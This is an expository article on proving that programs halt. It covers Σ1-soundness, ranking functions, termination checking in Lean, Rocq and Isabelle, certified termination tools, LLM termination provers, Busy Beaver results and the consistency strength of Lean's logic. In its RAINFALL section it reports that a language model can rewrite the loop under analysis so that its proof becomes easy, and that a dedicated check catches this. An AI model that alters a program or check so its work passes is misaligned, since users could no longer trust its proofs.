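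As with s, the program for M always halts because T is Σ1-sound, but T cannot prove that it always halts. If it could, M's running time, which is at least M(x), would eventually have to be smaller than M(x). If we add the Σ1-soundness of T to T as an axiom, the stronger theory proves that the program for M always halts. It therefore accepts a slower program than any that T accepts, and its ceiling is higher.

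Set theory easily proves Goodstein's theorem using ordinals. In *Fast Goodstein Walks*, Fernández-Duque and Weiermann (2021) built a harder version of the Goodstein process from fast-growing functions. It always ends, but Kripke–Platek set theory, a weak relative of ZFC, cannot prove that it does. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) gives a process whose termination is unprovable even in ID₂, a considerably stronger theory.

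A program can run for an extremely long time even if the proof that it halts is short. If T is Σ1-sound, there is a longest run among programs with halting proofs of at most L symbols, because there are only finitely many such proofs. As L increases, this longest run grows faster than any function that T can prove total, because a general theorem needs a long proof only once, and applying it to a particular input takes few extra symbols. For example, once set theory has proved Goodstein's theorem, one more line proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from 16 ends. That sequence has more terms than Graham's number, a famously huge number from combinatorics.

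### Getting the number of steps out of a proof

Some halting proofs contain a bound on the running time that the theorem leaves out. Suppose f is a computable function whose values are natural numbers, and a program checks whether f(0) ≤ f(1), then whether f(1) ≤ f(2), and so on, halting at the first success. One proof that it halts is that f has a smallest value, say f(i), so f(i) ≤ f(i + 1). This is correct but doesn't help anyone find i. Another proof is that the values of f keep falling as long as the program keeps running, and they can fall at most f(0) times, so the program halts after at most f(0) + 1 checks.

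The second proof is constructive. Constructive logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, and a proof that some number exists has to provide a way to find it. A method called realizability converts a constructive proof of "for every n there is a step count s" into a program that takes n and returns s. In Stérin's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 proved, among other results, that constructive arithmetic has a computable interpretation of this kind.

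Most mathematicians write classical proofs, which use the rule that every statement is true or false. This matters less for halting claims than one might expect, because in 1978 Harvey Friedman published a way to convert any proof in PA that a program halts into a constructive one.

1. An older translation turns the classical proof of A into a constructive proof of "not not A".
2. In constructive logic, "not X" means "X implies a contradiction". So the last line reads "if A implies a contradiction, then there is a contradiction".
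3. Replace "a contradiction" with A everywhere in the proof, and each equation E with "E or A". Every step remains valid.
4. The last line now amounts to "if A implies A, then A". Since A does imply A, this proves A.

The conversion works because A is a Σ1 sentence, and the replacement preserves its meaning. It also works for "the program halts on every input", by treating the input n as an arbitrary fixed number. Friedman extended the method to set theory.

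The resulting program isn't necessarily faster than the original. If the termination proof relies on a descent through the ordinals, the extracted program may have to follow that descent one step at a time. A formula such as f₃(3) − 2 is much more useful, but finding it took separate mathematical work.

In practice, proof assistants often can't calculate the number. In *Implementing the Goodstein Function in λ-Calculus*, Felgenhauer (2026) proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the Goodstein function always terminates. Part of the definition converts a number into the special base notation, but this conversion is defined only as the inverse of another function, with no method for computing it. A comment in the file notes that it is "not executable as currently defined". Felgenhauer therefore also wrote a version that a computer can run, at least in principle. The program for the sequence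 starting from 16 is 195 bits long.

In Lean, a program cannot generally extract a step count from a proof that one exists, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, does provide a name for such a number, but no instructions for computing it, so an evaluation that reaches this name gets stuck.

Even without added axioms, evaluation can fail to finish. Lean's kernel evaluates an expression by simplifying it until no rule applies, a process called normalization. In 2020 Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand published an example in which this process never ends, for a kind of type theory that includes Lean's. One therefore can't rely on the kernel to simplify a halting proof to a number, although the example doesn't make any theorem false.

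If the theory is Σ1-sound, running the program and counting its steps will always find the running time. Mathlib's Nat.find function does much the same. Given a checkable property and a proof that some number has it, the compiled function tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number with the property. It uses the proof only as a guarantee that the search will end.

But this gives no advance warning of when the program will stop. After a year, the person waiting knows only that the program needs more than a year. To know beforehand how long it could take, they need a theorem that states a bound. Trusting such a theorem also requires a weaker assumption about the theory than trusting one that states only that the program halts.

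## How do AI systems produce termination proofs, and how are they checked?

Most termination proofs, by people or AI systems, name a quantity that falls at every step of the program and cannot fall forever. Finding the quantity can be hard, but checking that it falls is routine, so a language model can guess and a proof checker can reject the bad guesses. Some AI systems answer only "it terminates", which is often right but gives the reader no proof to check.

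### A value that keeps falling

The loop below is binary search, which finds where a word belongs in an alphabetical list. The right place always lies between the positions lo and hi.

```
while lo < hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down
    if the word at mid comes before ours:  lo = mid + 1
    otherwise:                             hi = mid
```

To prove that this loop halts, look at the gap hi − lo. During a round, mid is at least lo and less than hi. If the loop sets lo to mid + 1, lo moves up and the gap shrinks. If it sets hi to mid, hi moves down and the gap shrinks again. The gap is a whole number and the loop stops when it reaches 0, so a gap of a million allows at most a million rounds. (About 20 are enough, because the gap at least halves each time, but the termination proof doesn't need this.)

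A common mistake is to write lo = mid instead of lo = mid + 1. If lo is 3 and hi is 4, mid is 3, so lo can stay at 3 forever. The proof then fails because the gap between lo and hi stays at 1.

A quantity like the gap is called a measure or a ranking function. Its values must come from a well-founded order, meaning one with no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers are well-founded, but the positive fractions are not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on decreases forever. A program that keeps halving a positive fraction until it reaches 0 therefore never stops.

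Every deterministic program that halts has a measure, the number of steps it has left to run. This measure does not help in finding a proof, because using it requires already knowing that the number is finite. Provers therefore search for measures they can write as simple formulas in the program's variables.

### When one number is not enough

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop, where x and y can start at any whole numbers:

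```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts below 0, x grows at first, but once y is positive, x falls in every round. The loop always halts, but no measure of the form ax + by + c proves it. One round lowers such a measure by ay − b. If a is not 0, ay − b is zero or negative for some y, so the measure doesn't fall there. If a is 0, b must be negative for the measure to fall, and then the measure drops below 0 for large y even while x is still positive.

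A pair of numbers works. The first number is 1 − y as long as y is at most 0, and 0 after that. The second is x. We compare pairs as a dictionary compares words, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. This is called a lexicographic order. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, the loop runs as follows:

| Rounds completed | x | y | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | (3, 5) |
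| 1 | 7 | −1 | (2, 7) |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | (1, 8) |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | (0, 8) |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | (0, 7) |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | (0, 5) |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | (0, 2) |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | loop ends |

The pair falls in every round, although x rises in the first two.

### How little logic this takes

Suppose a pair of natural numbers could fall forever. At some point the first number would reach the smallest value it ever takes and stay there. The second number would then have to fall in every later round, which is impossible.

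The only induction here is the step that finds a smallest m such that "some round gives the first number the value m". That is a Σ1 property, so the proof works in arithmetic with induction only for Σ1 formulas. The same argument works for triples and longer lists of any fixed length. Termination proofs for ordinary loops with measures like these therefore need much less than Peano arithmetic, let alone set theory. The textbook proof that Ackermann's function is defined everywhere also uses a pair, but it needs stronger induction because the function's recursive calls are nested. Proving that every Goodstein sequence terminates requires even stronger induction.

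An explicit measure also reduces what the reader has to assume about the theory. If the measure is computable, "on every input, the measure falls in every round" is a Π1 sentence, so, as with an explicit time bound, a proof of it guarantees its truth as long as the theory is consistent. The reader knows independently of the theory that pairs of natural numbers cannot fall forever, and can conclude that the loop halts.

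PA′, for example, cannot prove that any explicit measure of this kind falls whenever the program P takes a step. Someone who asks an AI prover for a termination proof should therefore ask for a separate theorem that gives the measure and states that it falls. If the theorem states only that the program halts, the measure is inside the proof, which people may not read.

### Termination inside proof assistants

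The proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle normally reject the definition of a function that calls itself unless the calls provably terminate, even when nobody has asked for a termination theorem.

A proof assistant has to check that recursive definitions terminate, because a non-terminating definition can make the logic inconsistent. Suppose a user could define f(n) = f(n) + 1. As a program, f runs forever, but in the logic f(0) is a number, and subtracting it from both sides of f(0) = f(0) + 1 gives 0 = 1. In Lean and Rocq, a proof is itself a kind of program, so unrestricted recursion would let a user prove any statement directly by writing "the proof of this statement is the proof of this statement".

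The simplest acceptable recursion works on smaller and smaller pieces of its input. For example, a function that adds up a list calls itself on the rest of the list. Rocq's kernel checks for this pattern directly. Euclid's method doesn't fit the pattern, because the remainder of a divided by b is not a piece of a or b. In Lean, the user can name b as the measure, and Lean requires a proof that the remainder is smaller than b whenever b is not 0. Lean uses this proof to build a more elaborate definition, containing only recursion the kernel already allows, and the kernel checks that definition.

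Isabelle does all of this outside the kernel. Paulson describes starting with a well-founded relation and proving by induction that the desired function exists. Bugs in the code that automates this cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step of the result. He compares building recursion into the kernel to what Bertrand Russell called "theft", and deriving it outside the kernel to "honest toil". He also notes that recursive functions in Rocq's kernel have caused several soundness bugs.

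If an AI system writes a program as an ordinary Lean function, Lean's acceptance of the definition shows that the function halts on every input. This does not hold for functions marked "partial", because Lean skips the termination check for them. Such a function can run, but Lean's logic contains no information about what it computes. A buyer of AI-written Lean code should therefore look for that marking.

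For programs in other languages, or for Turing machines, the prover defines a single execution step in Lean or Rocq and proves that some number of steps leads to a stopping state. The kernel checks this proof like any other.

### Certificates for automated tools

Long before language models, researchers built programs that search for termination proofs. These tools are large and have bugs. To guard against errors, a tool can output a certificate, a file that records its argument in enough detail for a separate program to check.

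A yearly competition tests the tools. Many of its problems concern rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing parts of an expression. One such system has the single rule "replace ba with ab". It terminates on every string of letters, because each replacement reduces the number of pairs in which a b comes before an a. According to the Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*, since 2007 some categories have had certified versions, in which a certifier checks the tools' output.

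The best-known certifier is CeTA, an ordinary program that its developers proved sound in Isabelle, meaning that the arguments it accepts are valid (Kirk and Thiemann, 2026, *CoCo 2026 Participant*). Isabelle's kernel checked that soundness proof once, so it doesn't have to check each termination proof. The user still has to trust the compiler that turned CeTA into a running program and make sure that the certificate is about the right rewriting system. Certifiers also compete to validate as many of the tools' arguments as possible, and CeTA won in 2025 (University of Innsbruck, *Certificates of winners*).

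The 2026 termination competition results show why termination proofs are worth checking. *termCOMP '26* (Frohn, 2026) reports on 16 new string-rewriting problems that Jörg Endrullis contributed as examples of systems that run forever without looping. For one of them, every tool produced a certified proof that the system terminates. For another, four tools found a certified loop. The tool AProVE produced a faulty termination proof for one of the 16. In a category for programs with integer variables, two tools contradicted each other, and the organizers could not determine which was right.

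Many certificates in the string-rewriting categories failed certification, and Frohn suspects that the system had stopped one tool, Matchbox, while it was still printing. But producing certificates doesn't necessarily make a tool weaker. In the category with Endrullis' problems, the version of AProVE that produces certificates did better than the version that doesn't.

### Models that only give a verdict

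*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on whether C programs terminate. The test set was all 2,328 termination problems from SV-COMP 2025, a software verification competition. About two thirds of the programs terminate on every input. The models received no special training or tools for the task.

A model could answer "terminates" with no argument at all. If it answered that the program can run forever, it also had to supply a witness, a graph that describes an infinite run. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked the witness. The scoring followed the competition's rules, which punish mistakes heavily:

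| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | 2 |
| "Can run forever", correct, with a valid witness | 1 |
| "Can run forever", correct, without a valid witness | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

To avoid these penalties, the researchers counted a verdict only if ten answers from the same model agreed, ignoring "unknown" answers. With this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Of the competition's dedicated tools, only the winner, PROTON, did better. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher.

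The models' witnesses were much worse than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program can run forever, its witness was valid only 41% of the time. Most of the invalid witnesses had the right format but described runs that UAutomizer rejected. The models did better when they could answer with a formula for the inputs on which the program runs forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right formula 87% of the time.

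There is no comparable figure for "terminates" because the competition format doesn't require a proof of that answer, even from dedicated tools. Sultan and colleagues report that PROTON sometimes falls back on "high-confidence" checks when it reports that a program terminates. A high score therefore means that a system is usually right about programs like those in the competition, but it doesn't prove that any particular program halts. Accuracy also falls as programs get longer, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

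### Models that propose a measure

Li and colleagues built RAINFALL, a system in which a language model has to supply the measure. RAINFALL marks four places in a C program, and the model fills them with code that declares the measure, saves its old value, computes its new value, and asserts that the new value is lower. The model must also assert that the measure stays at or above 0 while the loop runs.

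The first of three checks then compares the model's program with the original. On the loop with x and y, the model can replace x = x − y with x = x − 1, which makes the proof easy but changes the program. The second check looks for missing assertions. For example, the model may give a measure with two parts but assert only that the first part falls.

In the third check, UAutomizer tries to prove that no assertion can fail. On the same loop, the model proposed a two-phase measure, in which −y decreases until it is negative and x − 2 decreases after that. UAutomizer found a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1, where both values are already −1 but the loop still runs another iteration. RAINFALL sent this counterexample back to the model, which changed x − 2 to x, and the proof succeeded.

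The third check is a safety problem, and UAutomizer is good at those. Working alone, it proved termination for 283 of 358 test programs. PROTON, which also won the 2026 competition, proved 311. RAINFALL proved 333 using measures from the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 302 of them with the model's first attempt and the rest after feedback. On one half of the test set, RAINFALL failed on nine programs. For at least three of those, the model had found a valid measure that UAutomizer could not confirm within one minute but could within ten.

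The test programs each have a single loop and come from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. This matters less than it does for bare verdicts, because a memorized measure still has to pass the checks. A more serious limit is that RAINFALL's proofs depend on UAutomizer, which is a large program rather than a small kernel. These proofs are much better evidence than a model's opinion, but they require trusting more code than proofs accepted by Lean or Rocq. The method also assumes that integers never overflow.

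### The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value

The largest collection of kernel-checked halting results is the Rocq proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870, which volunteers finished in 2024. There are 16.7 trillion ways to write down a five-state machine. The proof cuts this to 181,385,789 by starting with a machine that has no instructions, running it, and trying the possible instructions only when the machine reaches a step that has none. This avoids, for example, checking machines separately when they differ only in instructions they never use.

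A series of programs called deciders then checks each machine. If a machine halts, running it for long enough proves that it does. To prove that a machine never halts, most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting ones, and that the machine cannot leave.

The deciders were proved correct in Rocq and then run inside it, so the final theorem doesn't depend on any outside calculation, whereas CeTA runs outside Isabelle. The whole Rocq check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The deciders could not decide thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

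The result also relies on only a weak assumption about the theory behind Rocq. The proof contains finished runs for the machines that halt and proves Π1 sentences for the others, so the value of BB(5) is right if the theory is consistent and the kernel made no mistake. The proof uses one extra axiom, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, but *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* notes that this axiom could have been avoided with more work.

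### AI on the remaining machines

The Busy Beaver proofs have since become a test for AI provers. In 2025, AI systems had proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the proof of BB(4). Claude Opus 4.6 proved nearly all of the lemmas in the experiment by Stérin and Forster, at a cost it estimated at about $234. Many of its proofs were shorter than the originals, but a reader who sampled five found that this was mostly because they put several lines on one. The model was given a plan in which every lemma was already stated. Stérin concludes that people can now design a formal proof and leave the details to a model.

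Since then AI systems have settled machines that no person had solved. Lists kept by bbchallenge, the volunteer project behind the BB(5) proof, record the following:

- In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 proved that the last 140 undecided Fractran programs of size 21 never halt. A week later, its work had left only three undecided programs of size 22, down from about 2,000.
- In October 2026 contributors used GPT-6 and Aristotle, another AI prover, to produce 22 Lean proofs about machines with two states and five symbols. In November Rocq confirmed all 22 results, which leaves 37 such machines undecided.

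The second case is unusually strong evidence, because two proof assistants with separately written kernels agree on the results.

Six-state machines are harder. The number of undecided ones fell from 1,094 at the end of June 2026 to 608 at the end of October, but the lists don't say how much of this was due to AI. Some of the rest lead to open problems in mathematics. The best known is Antihydra. Its tape repeatedly takes the form of a block of a ones, a single zero, and a block of b ones, starting with a = 0 and b = 4. From there it follows three rules:

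- If b is even, say 2k, then a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3k + 2.
- If b is odd, say 2k + 1, and a is above 0, then a goes down by 1 and b becomes 3k + 3.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

Antihydra halts only if odd values of b at some point outnumber even ones by more than two to one. If b behaves like a random number, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has proved that it never happens.

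*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that finds rules like these automatically. The system simulates a machine for five million steps and picks out recurring tape patterns. Google's model Gemini then writes a short program that predicts each pattern from the one before. The observed run may never reach some cases, such as the one in which Antihydra halts, so Gemini can also start the machine on tapes it chooses. Gemini agents then prove the rules in Lean. They may correct the rules as they go but may not change the machine's definition or starting point.

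The system found and proved rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had analyzed before, and for 15 machines that volunteers had already studied. For each of the 11, Lean's kernel has accepted a proof that the machine halts if and only if its rules lead to a halting case. It is still unknown whether the rules for any of these 11 machines ever lead to one.

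## Are the logics behind Lean and other proof assistants Σ1-sound?

Most logicians believe that the logics behind Lean and other proof assistants are Σ1-sound, but nobody can prove this without assumptions that go beyond the logic in question. Lean's logic is Σ1-sound if and only if the set theory ZFC∞ is. ZFC∞ consists of ZFC plus, for each natural number n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

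### Types as sets, and sets as types

Lean's logic, like Rocq's, is a version of the calculus of inductive constructions. Every object in it has a type. The number 3 has type Nat, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves, so proving a statement means constructing an object whose type is that statement. Statements belong to a collection called Prop, and other types belong to universes. Type 0 contains Nat and most everyday types, Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on.

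Lean's library adds three axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one concerns treating related objects as equal, and the third is the axiom of choice, which picks an object from any type that has one. Carneiro (2025) notes in *Lean4Lean* that the kernel implements the theory without these axioms.

In *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), Werner translates between type theory and set theory in both directions. To translate types into sets, he turns a false statement into the empty set, a true statement into a set with one element, and a function type into the set of all functions between two sets. A universe becomes a set that must contain, among other things, the set of all functions between any two of its members, so Werner uses an inaccessible cardinal to get a large enough set.

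To translate sets into types, Werner represents each set as a tree, following an idea of Peter Aczel. The root has a branch for each element, and each branch leads to the tree for that element. For example, the set {∅, {∅}} is a root with two branches, one of which ends immediately while the other continues for one more step. These trees satisfy the axioms of ZFC if one assumes excluded middle (the rule that every statement is true or false) and suitable forms of choice. With another universe, all the smaller trees form a set, which serves as an inaccessible cardinal. Werner expected this last step to work but had not yet checked it by computer.

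In his 2019 thesis, Mario Carneiro adapted the types-to-sets translation to Lean's rules. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) presents this thesis. Together, the two translations show that Lean's logic and ZFC∞ are equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other.

The separate axioms for each n matter because the single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" is strictly stronger. With it, one can prove that ZFC∞, and hence Lean's logic, is consistent. Lean cannot prove its own logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent.

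### Why equiconsistency is not enough

Hales cites Werner's paper to reassure mathematicians that they can translate their work between set theory and type theory. Someone who relies on a halting proof needs more than the equiconsistency of the two theories. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is also equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". Yet the second theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC halts, which is false if ZFC is consistent.

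So even if ZFC∞ is Σ1-sound, equiconsistency alone does not rule out Lean proving false halting claims. Ruling this out requires comparing the theorems of the two theories.

### The same theorems about numbers

Bresolin and Mamino make this comparison for second-order arithmetic, which can express statements about all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers. These include statements that a program halts on one input, on every input, or under every fair schedule, but not statements about all functions on the real numbers.

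They translate each sentence φ as users of each system would expect. In set theory, φ becomes a statement about the usual set-theoretic natural numbers, where 0 is the empty set and each number is the set of all smaller numbers. In Lean, it becomes a statement about Nat. They show that ZFC∞ proves the first translation exactly when Lean proves the second.

The direction from Lean to set theory goes as follows:

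1. Suppose Lean proves φ. The proof uses finitely many universes, so ZFC∞ has enough inaccessible cardinals to interpret them by Carneiro's method.
2. Under this interpretation, φ becomes a set and the proof becomes an element of it. The set is therefore not empty, which means that φ is true in the interpretation.
3. The interpretation of Nat is a copy of the set-theoretic numbers, with the same zero, successor, addition and multiplication. So φ is true of the set-theoretic numbers, and since ZFC∞ suffices for all of this reasoning, it proves φ.

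The direction from set theory to Lean uses Werner's trees:

1. Suppose ZFC∞ proves φ. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so it needs only n inaccessible cardinals for some n.
2. In a high enough universe, Lean proves that the trees satisfy these axioms, and therefore that φ is true of the trees' own natural numbers.
3. The trees' numbers match the elements of Nat one to one, and the trees' sets of numbers match Lean's. By induction on how φ is built up, φ is true of one if and only if it is true of the other. So Lean proves φ about Nat.

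Bresolin and Mamino formalized the second direction in Lean 4, in particular the matching of numbers in its last step.

Lean is therefore Σ1-sound exactly when ZFC∞ is. Suppose ZFC∞ is Σ1-sound and Lean proves that a program halts. Then ZFC∞ proves it too, so the program halts. The same argument works with Lean and ZFC∞ swapped. It also works for more complex claims in second-order arithmetic, so Lean is Σ2-sound, for example, exactly when ZFC∞ is.

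Nobody has formalized the direction Lean users rely on, from Lean to set theory. Bresolin and Mamino explain that doing so would require formalizing Carneiro's work in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory. It could also yield a program that translates Lean proofs of such statements into set-theoretic proofs for separate checking.

The paper proof also has a gap, because Carneiro's thesis predates Lean 4. Lean 4's kernel accepts more kinds of inductive definition and adds a rule for when two structures are equal. *Lean4Lean* acknowledges that these changes "significantly impact the theory" and that the 2019 soundness proof no longer applies directly, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them. There is no sign that the additions make Lean's logic unsound.

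The basic argument is short, and users of Lean's online forum worked it out in a day. Replying to Rute (2025) in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, James Hanson added that the correspondence covers only theorems whose *statements* don't mention Lean's choice operator, though their proofs may use it freely. A reader of a halting theorem should therefore check that the definition of the program doesn't involve choice.

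### Halting inside a model

Bresolin and Mamino also give an example of a bad translation. Lean proves that ZFC is consistent, because Werner's trees are a model of ZFC. By Gödel's theorems, the theory consisting of ZFC and the statement "ZFC is inconsistent" is therefore consistent and has a model. Lean can carry out this argument and so construct a model N in which ZFC is inconsistent.

In the nonstandard model N, the program searching ZFC for a contradiction halts. Lean also proves that this program does not halt after any number of steps of type Nat. The two theorems don't conflict, because the program halts in N only after a nonstandard number of steps, which corresponds to no value of type Nat.

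A Lean theorem of the form "this model of set theory satisfies the sentence 'e halts'" therefore doesn't imply that e halts, even if Lean is Σ1-sound, because the model might be N. To imply that e halts, the theorem has to state that e halts after some number of steps of type Nat, or concern a model whose numbers provably match Nat, such as Werner's trees. This is worth checking when an AI prover has chosen the formulation.

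### Reasons to believe ZFC∞

The main argument for ZFC∞ comes from the picture of sets that its axioms describe. In this picture, sets form in stages, starting from nothing. Each stage contains all sets whose elements appeared earlier, and the stages continue as far as possible, past one inaccessible cardinal after another. If this picture is right, the axioms are true and so is everything they imply. The natural numbers appear at early stages and are the standard ones, so every program that ZFC∞ proves to halt does halt.

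A much weaker assumption would be enough, namely that for each n, some model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals has only standard natural numbers. Any halting proof in ZFC∞ uses only finitely many inaccessibles, so its conclusion is true in one of these models. In that model, the program halts after s steps for some standard number s, so a real computer running it would also halt after s steps.

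For this reason, someone can reject inaccessible cardinals and still trust the halting theorems that use them. If we take a universe of sets that satisfies ZFC∞ and remove everything from the first inaccessible cardinal upward, what remains satisfies ZFC and contains no inaccessible cardinals. But it still contains countable models of ZFC with any given number of inaccessibles, and the natural numbers of these models are standard. An axiom can therefore be false of the universe of sets without implying any false halting claims.

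Experience is weaker evidence for Σ1-soundness than it seems. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, but this supports only its consistency. They would also have found no contradiction in the theory "ZFC plus ZFC is inconsistent", which is not Σ1-sound if ZFC is consistent. Running a program can't refute a false claim that it halts either, because the program just keeps running and an observer can't rule out that it will halt later.

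There are also reasons for doubt:

- People have been wrong about an intuitive picture of sets before. The idea that every property defines a set seemed clear until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901. The picture of stages blocks Russell's argument, but it is still an informal picture.
- Some logicians doubt that "all subsets of an infinite set" is a definite collection. Solomon Feferman, following Hermann Weyl, defended a much weaker kind of mathematics that avoids this idea.
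- If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that adding an inaccessible cardinal is safe, even if one assumes that ZFC is consistent. Bauer (2011), in *Inconsistency of Inaccessibility*, remarks that computer scientists use type universes routinely and thereby put "a lot of trust into inaccessibles".

Set theorists study many axioms much stronger than the existence of inaccessible cardinals, and Carneiro's thesis calls this assumption relatively weak. A person who accepts the picture of stages for ZFC has little reason to stop just before the first inaccessible. The doubt about all subsets is more fundamental, but it applies to ZFC itself and so to the usual foundation of mathematics. It concerns whether the axioms have a clear meaning, and nobody has turned it into an argument that some particular program runs forever although ZFC proves that it halts.

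### Other proof assistants

Several proof assistants rest on weaker assumptions than Lean does. The table lists some theories, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with an assumption that implies it is Σ1-sound.

| Theory | Where people use it | Enough for Σ1-soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | mostly as an object of study | induction is true of the standard numbers |
| Martin-Löf type theory with universes | Agda builds on it | second-order arithmetic is Σ1-sound |
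| Higher-order logic (HOL) | HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | an infinite set and its repeated power sets exist |
| ZFC | most of Metamath's main library | ZFC has a model with standard numbers |
| Calculus of inductive constructions with choice | Lean, Rocq with added axioms | ZFC∞ is Σ1-sound |
| Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | Mizar | every set belongs to a universe as large as an inaccessible cardinal |

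HOL starts with an infinite type and builds further types from it, such as the type of functions from one type to another. Each type can be interpreted as a set by taking power sets finitely many times. ZFC proves that these sets exist, so it also proves that HOL is Σ1-sound. This requires neither an inaccessible cardinal nor the axiom of replacement, which says that applying a definable rule to every element of a set gives another set.

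Universes alone don't make a type theory strong. According to *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016), Martin-Löf type theory with universes is as strong as a modest extension of Kripke–Platek set theory, a weak fragment of ZFC. Adding univalence, an axiom that treats equivalent types as equal, doesn't change this, even though the first models of univalence used inaccessible cardinals. Lean's logic is much stronger because of Prop. A statement in Prop can refer to all types in all universes, including ones far larger than anything used to define Prop.

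*Proof-irrelevant model of CC with predicative induction and judgmental equality* (Lee and Werner, 2011) gives a model of the calculus behind Rocq, assuming infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. That assumption is enough, but the calculus without extra axioms may need less.

For an ordinary loop with a simple measure, even PA is more than enough.

### Choice adds no halting theorems to set theory

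An axiom audit lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and people who distrust the axiom of choice sometimes worry when it appears there. According to an August 2026 count on Reservoir, Lean's package index, about two thirds of Mathlib's 437,429 theorems depend on choice.

In set theory, any claim about programs that can be proved with the axiom of choice can also be proved without it. Inside any universe satisfying ZF, which is ZFC without choice, Gödel's constructible sets satisfy all of ZFC. The constructible sets have the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication as the original universe, so a sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in both. Logicians call this absoluteness. If ZFC proves that a program halts, then ZF proves that the statement that it halts is true in the constructible sets, and therefore that the program halts. The same argument works with n inaccessible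 cardinals, because they remain inaccessible among the constructible sets.

The continuum hypothesis, about how many real numbers there are, is harmless for the same reason. Its negation is harmless too, because a method called forcing can make the hypothesis false by adding new sets but no new natural numbers. But assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists does let set theory prove new theorems about programs, such as that the search for a contradiction in ZFC never halts.

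### Excluded middle makes type theory strong

Choice is used for more in Lean than in set theory, because Lean's library also derives excluded middle from it, using the axiom that equivalent statements are equal. Park (2026) proves in *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* that the derivation needs this axiom. In Park's model, each statement becomes true at some stage 0, 1, 2 and so on, or never. Choice holds because one can always pick an element that appears as early as possible. Excluded middle fails because there is no stage by which every statement that ever becomes true has done so. The model covers a large part of Lean's type theory.

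Choice also lets Lean prove the axiom of replacement for Werner's trees. Suppose a user proves in Lean that for every x in a set there is exactly one y with some property. Lean generally doesn't let users extract data from a proof, so without choice this proof doesn't give the function from x to y needed to build the tree containing all the y's. Logicians therefore expected Lean's type theory without choice to be much weaker than ZF.

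This turned out to be wrong if one keeps excluded middle. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in Lean that ZF is consistent, using two universes and none of Lean's three axioms. The theorem assumes excluded middle only as a hypothesis.

Lean makes an exception to the rule about extracting data because termination proofs need it, and the proof uses this exception. A proof that a relation has no infinite descent from a certain object allows a recursive definition that follows the relation downward from that object. Euclid's method uses such a recursion on numbers. Carneiro uses it on a type as large as the type of all trees, to compute ordinals that a statement only describes. This recursion supplies the missing sets for replacement, unless some stage in the hierarchy of sets is already a model of ZF. In either case ZF has a model, so it is consistent.

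If ZF is consistent, it therefore cannot prove this type theory consistent. So avoiding choice doesn't reduce the consistency strength behind a Lean proof to that of PA or HOL. Carneiro expects each further universe to add an inaccessible cardinal, as it does with choice, but has not checked this.

Nobody knows yet whether excluded middle is necessary. For PA and ZF, Friedman's translation shows that it adds no new termination theorems. For Lean's type theory, it is unknown whether the version with no axioms and no hypotheses already proves ZF consistent. It is also unknown how strong the theory is if this kind of recursion is restricted to types in the lowest universe, where most ordinary termination proofs use it.

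The result also illustrates what AI provers can contribute here. Claude models proposed several of the main constructions, including the recursion, and wrote most of the roughly 2,000 lines of Lean. Several earlier arguments were wrong, and one gap was discovered only during formalization.

### Measuring what one proof needs

A particular halting proof may need far less than all of ZFC∞, so software that measures how much it needs would be useful. An axiom audit doesn't measure this, because much of Lean's strength comes from its rules for types and universes, which the audit doesn't list. Hanson (2025), in *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, points out that Lean would report a constructive proof of PA's consistency as using no axioms, although PA cannot prove its own consistency.

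Another approach is to count universes. In the discussion following Rute (2024) in *Theory of Lean with n universes*, Carneiro imagines a kernel that reports an error for any universe above some level n. If this kernel accepts a proof of a statement about numbers, then ZFC with about n inaccessible cardinals proves it too. The count has to include every universe that comes up while the kernel checks the proof, not just those the user wrote down.

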